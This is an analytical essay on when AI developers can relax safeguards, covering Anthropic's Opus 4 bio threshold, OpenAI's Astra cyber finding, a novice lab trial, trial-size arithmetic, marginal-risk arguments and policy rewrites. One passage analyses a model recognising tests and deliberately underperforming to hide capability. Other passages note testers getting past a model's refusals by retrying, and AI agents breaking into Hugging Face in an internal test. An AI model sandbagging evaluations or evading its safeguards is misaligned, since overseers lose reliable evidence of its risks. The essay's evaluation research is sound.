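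The tests of that next model, Claude Opus 4, were ambiguous. In one trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts the ASL-3 threshold for this trial at 2.8 times, and adds that all participants had critical failures.

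On those figures, Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. But the groups had only 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which listed no such trial by the six other developers it covered. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either side of the 63%. The top of that range, 76%, is about three times the control group's score, so the trial couldn't establish whether the model was above or below the threshold of 2.8. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

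Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 and kept testing it. Anthropic wrote that it "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It didn't commit to doing so, or say what evidence would be enough or when it would decide. This condition for relaxing the protections was also looser than the underlying policy, which let a model stay at ASL-2 only if it was sufficiently far below the threshold.

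Anthropic doesn't appear to have used the clause. By February 2026 it was requiring ASL-3 safeguards for every model whose general capabilities were similar to Opus 4's or greater. It used automated tests to make the comparison and reserved the more expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. It didn't repeat the weapons-planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. A provisional judgement about Opus 4 had become the threshold for later models, although nobody had settled whether that judgement was right.

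Karnofsky wrote that same month that compelling evidence of high risk was still lacking. Anthropic acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and later models, for three reasons. The company doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that turns theory into results. And Anthropic has to test its models on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. More automated testing would do little to reduce any of these sources of uncertainty.

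Anthropic changed some of the protections. It gave offline monitoring (checking conversations after the fact) a lower priority because the results were hard to act on, and it altered the classifiers several times. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger, eleven-month gap in the protections that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. None of this amounts to a finding that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

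Results from newer models have given Anthropic less reason to find out whether Opus 4 needed its classifier, since few people will care about the answer for a superseded model. Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on a virology test where Anthropic had set its ASL-3 line at 0.8. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the later Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had "likely crossed" the threshold for helping non-experts make known weapons. A later finding was that Fable 5 could give significant uplift. These findings concern stronger models, so they don't show that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.

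### How OpenAI's precautionary findings turned out

OpenAI took a similar step in biology. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High threshold. The next month it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, and as a precaution treated it as High. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said since whether the product met the threshold.

In cybersecurity, the question of whether evidence of dangerous capability can be overturned was answered within weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed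 that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the finding. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen the flaws during training, which could have inflated its score, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

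Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The classification is still open to dispute. One version of the Critical threshold requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described only a few targets in detail, though it may have had other evidence that it didn't publish. But persuading OpenAI that it had read its threshold too broadly wouldn't change the fact that the attacks worked.

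Testers can check a model's cyber capability directly by having it attack real software in an isolated environment and seeing whether the attack succeeds. In under a month, such tests can demonstrate a capability that had been in doubt. No laboratory can ethically let novices try to make a pandemic pathogen, so biologists have to use harmless substitutes and then argue about how closely these resemble the real task. Doubts about a model's biological capability can therefore remain unresolved after the model is no longer in use.

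Of these three precautionary findings, the developer confirmed one and left two unresolved. There is no known public case of Anthropic or OpenAI later revising such a finding downward. Anthropic's log of policy changes, which runs to May 2026, lists none, but it covers changes to the policy, not findings about individual models, so it could easily miss one. Three cases are too few to show that such doubts usually prove justified.

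### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether the Opus 4 trigger was mistaken comes from outside Anthropic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with safety classifiers off.

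Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, before random assignment, four hours on how to use AI models. They had to work out their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants finished three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used as a research tool.

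Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4% with AI models and 18.8% without, and experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 27% and 12%.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

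The interval is so wide that the models could have cut novices' chances by a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. Experts also haven't agreed on how much uplift would be dangerous, so even a precise estimate of 1.4 wouldn't have settled the question.

The main result is equally weak evidence of safety. Suppose the models either give no help or double a novice's chance of completing the sequence. If each possibility is paired with the baseline success rate that best fits the data, the observed result is only about 2.6 times as likely under "no help" as under doubling. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still give doubling a chance of about 28%.

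Still, the trial is evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models could enable a quarter of novices to finish this sequence in eight weeks. If they could, the researchers would almost certainly have seen far more than four successes. The researchers also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, by supplying an equipped laboratory and simplifying the DNA work. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, or practise with the models more than these participants did.

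In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on a written plan as people without it. In the lab, people with a set of models that included Opus 4 did perhaps 1.4 times as well as people without them. The two numbers measure different things, so they can't be compared exactly, but the lab participants' experience suggests why writing might be easier to improve than lab work. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

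The trial is too out of date to show whether today's models are dangerous. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the trial's last weeks, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model. The trial's timing is very well suited to judging whether Anthropic was mistaken in May 2025, but the answer is still unclear.

### How many people a decisive trial would need

The trial was inconclusive mainly because so few people in either group succeeded. A standard formula gives the number of people each group needs:

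n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a rise from 6% to 12%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 350

That is about 700 people, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If each attended 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend about 109,000 hours in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

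Removing a safeguard instead requires evidence that any uplift is tolerably small. Suppose the model gives no help and 6% of each group succeeds. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls below the largest tolerable rise in the success rate.

| What the trial has to show | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 6% to 12% exists | 350 |
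| Any rise is smaller than 6 percentage points | 250 |
| Any rise is smaller than 3 percentage points | 980 |
| Any rise is smaller than 2 percentage points | 2,200 |

If the tolerable rise is cut to a third of its size, the trial needs nine times as many people. This kind of trial therefore soon becomes impractical when a danger is so severe that even a small rise matters.

Easier tasks would allow smaller trials. If 30% succeeded without the model and 60% with it, 40 people in each group would be enough. But easier tasks are also less like building a weapon. Tracking intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, recovers some of the lost information, but a person who gets further through a procedure and then fails has still not made anything.

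Because a decisive trial is so hard to run, whether a safeguard can be removed depends heavily on who has to prove what. After an inconclusive trial, a safeguard stays if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but lapses if someone has to show that the model is dangerous to keep it. Anthropic's policy required showing safety, which largely explains why Opus 4's protections stayed in place after the evidence no longer supported them.

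Records of real misuse can't yet replace trials. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that some people try to misuse models this way, but not how much a model improved their chances. Because Anthropic stopped these people, the cases also don't show what they would have achieved without its safeguards.

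### Why a low score reassures less than a high score alarms

Developers treat a test result as a lower bound on a model's capability because an attacker may get the model to do more than the testers did. OpenAI tries to reduce this difference by testing with a model's most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that helps a model plan and use tools.

Testers sometimes miss things. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model answer several times or asking it to reason step by step. It thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low, but a reassuring score from such a test would still have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

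However, the lower bound applies to what the model can produce, not to what people gain from it. For one virology task, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts. A novice who can't tell which of the five answers is correct doesn't get the benefit of the best one. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used the models more were not detectably better at growing cells, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Expert testing can therefore overstate uplift even while it understates the model's ability. So evidence could still show that a trigger was mistaken, although a trial with novices can miss uplift to later users, who may be better at getting help from models.

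A reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. A developer that initially puts the chance of danger at 50% can lower it to 10% after a reassuring result. But if there is also a 30% chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability, dangerous models get a reassuring result 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), and the same result lowers the estimate only to about 29%.

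A model's ability to hide a dangerous capability during testing weakens an alarming result much less than a reassuring one. An alarming result would raise the developer's estimate that the model has the capability from 50% to 90% if the model could not hide it, and still raises the estimate to about 86% if the model can. A model's ability to recognise tests therefore mostly weakens the evidence that a developer would use to remove a safeguard.

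If a model may be hiding its capabilities, OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a test that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. The second response makes a downward revision even harder. Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. That may be right, but outsiders don't always accept a developer's reassurance. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The review did not cover Anthropic's work on biology, but a developer wanting to lower a safeguard there would face similar questions.

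A model that detects a test may hide an ability, but it can't demonstrate one it lacks. Even if Astra had detected that OpenAI was testing it, its attack on the browser would still have worked.

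## Whether rivals' releases and better defences justify lower safeguards

Even a confirmed finding, like the one about Astra, leaves open whether a model's safeguards should stay. Other developers may release models that can do the same things, or software makers may fix the flaws that such a model would exploit. In either case, a developer could argue that the safeguard has become pointless even though the model hasn't changed. But better defences make the world safer, whereas a rival's dangerous release does the opposite.

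### The argument from marginal risk

The argument from rivals' releases goes like this:

1. A safeguard is useful only if it prevents harm that would otherwise happen.
2. An attacker whom one model refuses will turn to the next best tool.
3. If that tool is a rival's model that is just as capable and doesn't refuse, the attacker's chance of success stays the same.
4. The safeguard then prevents nothing, but it still blocks legitimate users and costs money to run.
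5. The developer should therefore remove it.

The steps probably hold for some releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds very little risk if it only provides what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But it reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives, so developers often lack the evidence for the third step. A comparison made on release day can also go out of date, because users may later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

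The second step is doubtful because not every attacker would switch to another model. Suppose that 100 people a year try to get dangerous help from a popular hosted model, and that an equally capable model without safeguards exists. If 30 of them would find that model and get it running, and the rest would give up, the hosted model's safeguards still stop 70 people. Running a published model can be hard. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the example of Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer published the weights in July 2026 but recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. An amateur couldn't use those weights unless someone else hosted the model.

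In a related argument for openness, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) claims that people who lose access to a model and have no supervised alternative move to tools that nobody monitors. By the same reasoning, a developer that turns away a suspicious user may lose its chance to notice what that user is planning. However, the evidence Gomes cites is mostly about smuggled AI chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots at work, which is a poor guide to how people who want to build weapons would behave.

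### How small steps add up

The main objection is that several developers can each apply this argument correctly and together cause serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 would-be attackers succeed when five developers all keep their safeguards. Each developer estimates that loosening its own safeguards would add 2 successful attackers per 100, and decides that this is not a meaningful increase. If all five loosen their safeguards, the number of successful attackers per 100 can triple, from 5 to 15.

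The steps add up in this way if each model reaches different attackers, perhaps because people use the model they already know, or if each developer releases something slightly more capable than the last. With a moving baseline, each developer measures only its own step, not the total. The fifth developer, for example, compares its model with a world in which 13 attackers already succeed.

If the five models are perfect substitutes, one unrestricted model is enough to raise the number of successes from 5 to 15. The first developer to loosen its safeguard adds all 10, and the other four add none. Once all five have loosened theirs, each can truthfully claim that its own marginal risk is zero, because attackers would use one of the other four models if it restored its safeguard. But if all five restored their safeguards, the number would fall back to 5, so the marginal risk for the group is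 10.

A developer could avoid this mistake by asking how much the risk would rise if every developer in its position did the same. Alternatively, the developers or a regulator could set a limit on the total. If the limit were 3 extra successes, each of the five developers could add 0.6, and a step that added 2 would be too large. But someone has to set the limit and divide it up, and one developer that refused to take part could use most of it.

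It is less clear how readily developers relax safeguards when rivals do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how reasonable responses to competition can leave everyone less safe, but notes that liability, coordination and the rewards for reliable products can change the outcome. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. Players' choices between safe and unsafe development followed their rival's choice in the previous round and showed no clear link to their own previous choice. The game leaves out most of what a company has to consider, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in practice.

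### Staying more protective than the rival

OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases requires it to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". This partly works. If every developer followed the rule, the one with the weakest safeguards could never use it, because no rival would be below it, so the lowest level of protection in the industry could never fall. But a developer that doesn't follow the rule can lower that level, and the others may then reduce theirs to just above it. Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 100 and five developers are at 90. If a sixth releases a comparable model at 10, this condition would let all five drop to 11.

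The condition also compares safeguards rather than the risk that remains, so a developer can be more protective than a rival and still add more risk. Suppose a rival's model has no safeguards and helps 3 more attackers in 100 succeed. A second developer's stronger model would help 10 more in 100, but its filter stops half of them, so it adds 5.

OpenAI's separate condition, that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk, protects better against small increases in risk adding up. But it only works if OpenAI counts other developers' likely responses and the combined effect of its own earlier adjustments, and it hasn't committed to doing either.

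Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have invoked its clause. OpenAI has had its clause since April 2025, and in May 2026 it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Rivals' releases may have influenced OpenAI's decisions less visibly, through its advisory group's view of the baseline risk.

### How soon comparable models appear

The faster rivals catch up, the sooner a developer can make the marginal-risk argument. Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can recall them. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on its combined capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the gap at three months and 7 points,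 and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025.

An average can hide large differences between skills. On a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In an attack on a simulated company network, which would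 take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Price and safeguards also affect how useful a rival's model is to an attacker. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. It occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got round this by retrying a few times.

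AISI warned that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. AISI had also tested only cyber skills, and wrote that readers can't draw inferences about other capabilities. A developer that wanted to loosen a biology safeguard because of a rival's release would need separate evidence about biology.

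A lag of a few months before open-weight models catch up also limits what the marginal-risk argument can justify. By the time an open-weight model matches a developer's best model, the developer has often released a better one. The argument then applies only to the older model, which fewer customers want.

### Time for defenders to prepare

The lag also gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time". A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model with safeguards, and vetted defenders can use that model to find and fix weaknesses before comparable abilities spread. By then, some of the attacks the safeguard was meant to stop no longer work, so removing it is less dangerous. The collective problem largely doesn't apply here, because a fixed flaw stays fixed however many developers loosen their safeguards.

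The clearest example is in cybersecurity. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public could use the model. That was about ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6.

A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack unpatched computers. Programmers keep writing new code, and a stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed. A round of patching is therefore a good reason to loosen safeguards on the model that defenders used to find the flaws, but a weaker reason to loosen them on its successor.

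Safeguards can slow defenders down. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Better access for vetted defenders could have solved this without loosening safeguards for the public.

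In biology, no one can send out an update that removes people's vulnerability to a disease. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and they could adopt this screening fairly quickly. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. A patch on 90% of computers protects those computers, whereas if 90% of suppliers screen, an attacker who finds one of the others may still get the DNA.

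Vaccines usually take years to develop, test, make and distribute. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took most of a year to reach authorisation after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited longer for doses. Since each vaccine covers only certain diseases, an AI developer could rarely cite one as a reason to remove a general biology safeguard.

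### Two formal models of release

Commey built a mathematical model of when to release an AI system with both good and bad uses, and so did Landolt and colleagues. Neither model directly covers removing a classifier, but deciding whether to give everyone abilities that only vetted users had before is similar to deciding when to release a system.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, access for selected defenders before a public release, published weights with safeguards, and published weights with almost none. Under controlled access, well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, λ per year, independently of the other. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model helps only those who still lack a substitute,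 so its expected benefit to a group at that point is:

gain from release = usefulness of the model to the group × e^(−λt)

With Commey's illustrative rates, attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year, release would give attackers about 39% of the model's full usefulness and defenders about 50%. In this example, the restriction holds defenders back more than the attackers it was aimed at. But opportunistic attackers, who have little ability to find a substitute, would gain almost 100%. The marginal-risk argument can therefore be wrong about amateurs even if it is right about hostile states.

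Even if a hostile state already has an equally good model, Commey finds release better only if the net yearly benefit of release exceeds the discount rate times the one-off loss from publishing a model that nobody can recall. The net benefit is the gain to defenders and other users minus the harm from extra opportunistic misuse. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and an invented loss of 10 units, the net benefit would have to be more than 3.5 units a year. The required benefit is lower for loosening safeguards on a hosted model, because the developer can restore them.

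Commey also calculated which policy did best for 2,048 combinations of inputs. Published weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, defenders-first access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and didn't estimate them from data, so these figures aren't probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower input ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. More informative than these totals is how the results varied with opportunistic misuse. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least misuse and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

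Landolt and colleagues model a race between an attacker and a defender over software flaws, played in weekly rounds. The attacker has to either find a flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The AI developer chooses how long defenders have its new model before attackers get it. Until then, attackers have only the previous generation of model.

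In the simulation, if attackers and defenders always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves defenders about as badly off as before. Withholding a new model from both sides doesn't give defenders an advantage either. Giving defenders a head start brings the attack frequency for Mythos Preview back down to 0.27. The best head start is 24 weeks when the two sides compete over two flaws and 12 weeks when they compete over one.

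Most of the inputs to this model are also uncertain. Only the nine-week installation time comes from real-world data. The language model GPT-5.1 estimated the chance of success at each step, such as writing a working exploit in a week, by playing five different security experts and working from published test results. The researchers tried a range of values for the downside of delay and then picked one. When they varied the success rates to reflect disagreement among the five experts, a head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. But GPT-5.1 played all five experts, so their estimates could share the same mistakes.

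The 24-week result also assumes that attackers can't get a comparable model elsewhere in the meantime. AISI's lag of four to seven months is about 17 to 30 weeks, so a comparable open-weight model could arrive before the head start ended. Commey's model allows for this possibility. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, the chance that defenders finish first is at most μ ÷ (μ + λ), however long the restriction lasts.

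The table applies this formula to three defences, assuming that attackers wait six months on average (λ = 2). This wait is close to AISI's figure for cyber, but its use for biology is invented, and so are the deployment times for screening and vaccines.

| Defence | Average time to deploy | Highest chance that it is ready before attackers have a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 63 days | 74% |
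| Screening of DNA orders | 1 year | 33% |
| New vaccine | 5 years | 9% |

For software, a developer could plausibly restrict a model, let vetted defenders use it to find and patch flaws, and loosen the restriction once enough computers have the patches. The date should depend on how many systems are protected, since a fixed number of months might pass with little done. When the defence is a vaccine, well-resourced attackers would probably find a substitute for the model long before the vaccine was ready, though the restriction would still stop opportunistic attackers in the meantime.

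Commey recommends that a developer specify in advance which events would make it reconsider a release decision, such as new foreign open-weight models, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing safeguards, or a failure to deploy promised defences. A developer that had loosened a safeguard because it expected patches would have reason to tighten it again if the patches never came.

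## What AI developers have relaxed, and the reasons they gave

A promise to tighten a safeguard again if patches never arrive matters only if the developer keeps it when keeping it is inconvenient. The third point on which the three positions disagree is how far people can trust developers to do so. The best evidence is what developers have already relaxed. Most known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they publish more than most developers about changes to their rules.

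### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version. It held back the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and others complained that they couldn't study the full model. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

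OpenAI used those nine months to gather evidence. Outside researchers found that readers thought the model's text fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. Despite these findings, OpenAI released the full model because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, two graduate students had also published a copy they had built themselves.

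The lack of visible misuse was weak evidence, since people who spread propaganda don't usually explain how they wrote it. Releasing GPT-2 in stages at least let OpenAI stop after any stage. GPT-2 turned out to be nearly harmless by later standards, so the case is little evidence of how a company behaves when a mistake could kill people.

### Changes to written requirements

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the harms its framework covered. It didn't claim that its models had become less persuasive or that it had found a better safeguard. Fortune reported that OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations. These measures apply after release, so OpenAI no longer had to assess a model's persuasive abilities under the framework beforehand. OpenAI argued that many of the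 problems related to persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". That may be right, but OpenAI kept biology in the framework even though pandemics need such solutions too.

Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing a high-risk one with suitable precautions. This change was smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, whereas "High" now describes what a model can do before they are applied. A model that was dangerous without safeguards but tolerable with them could pass under either rule. But OpenAI also deleted the "medium" level, saying it had played no operational part in the company's work. That left no defined level for the risk remaining after safeguards to meet, only the advisory group's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

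A change excluding more insiders from Anthropic's security standard took effect on May 14, 2025, about a week before the company first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy required the board to approve the change. In its public log, the company called the change a minor revision and gave no reason for it. Karnofsky later said that stopping such employees was unrealistic in the time available, which suggests that this was the reason. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, complained at the time that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. The company may only have been writing down what it had always meant, since its staff had disagreed about the standard, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that is what happened.

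Some changes affect the tests that trigger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush. The policy also called for tests showing that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to show this. It said its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, and amended the policy to reflect this.

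The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may be right, but a developer that tests less often or less carefully can end up with fewer safeguards without relaxing any of them.

### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

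Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, deleted language describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This also removed the implied promise to pause. The new version made protection of model weights against state-level attackers, which the research institute RAND calls Security Level 4, a recommendation for the whole industry.

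Anthropic also replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with a single one, close to the higher of the two. It dropped its promise to write an "affirmative case" at the lower threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. It removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without saying why.

The stated reasons were mainly competition and infeasibility. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Karnofsky also thought that Anthropic could not build state-level protection in time without a long pause.

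Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at about the same cost as the competitor. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its marginal risk is small, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report containing that argument.

Williams and Freund assessed the rewrite for GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, which published the assessment as their own view. They began rather negative and became more positive. As they saw it, Anthropic had three options:

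1. It could keep the pledge, pause when the time came, and fall behind.
2. It could keep the pledge and use the clause about rivals to avoid pausing, which would give it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.
3. It could drop the pledge, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company won't follow. Anthropic also had a fourth option, which they come close to suggesting. It could have replaced the pause with smaller promises it could keep, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of capability.

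They worried most that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. People notice when a company makes the sacrifice of pausing, but will react less strongly if it publishes a report admitting to high risk and then releases the model anyway. They qualified this worry because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and because the old clause had made the pledge conditional from the start. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic as the excuse, without adding anything in return.

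Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic's policy used to start from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. The policy now starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This could matter more than the loss of the pause, because Anthropic can now go without the stronger safeguards without relaxing anything.

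The rewrite also had little legal significance. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law just before the law took effect. Gallagher says this framework has risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic could therefore rewrite its main policy about two months later without weakening the document it had written for the law. Gallagher thinks other companies will do the same.

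Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, made the same complaint among others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who listed decisions that had burdened the company, including its aggressive biology filters and its delay of the Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that the burden was substantial, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic will accept burdens when it chooses to, but Calvin's complaint was about those it had promised to accept.

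### Disputes about whether a rule applied

A developer can loosen a requirement without rewriting it by reading it narrowly. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as High in cybersecurity. Before a model at that level is used on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. According to Gallagher, OpenAI conceded on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

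OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk. But the requirement itself doesn't include that condition, and both Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. OpenAI's reading also makes the requirement hard to enforce, because nobody can show that a safeguard must be applied if it depends on an ability that can't be reliably tested for.

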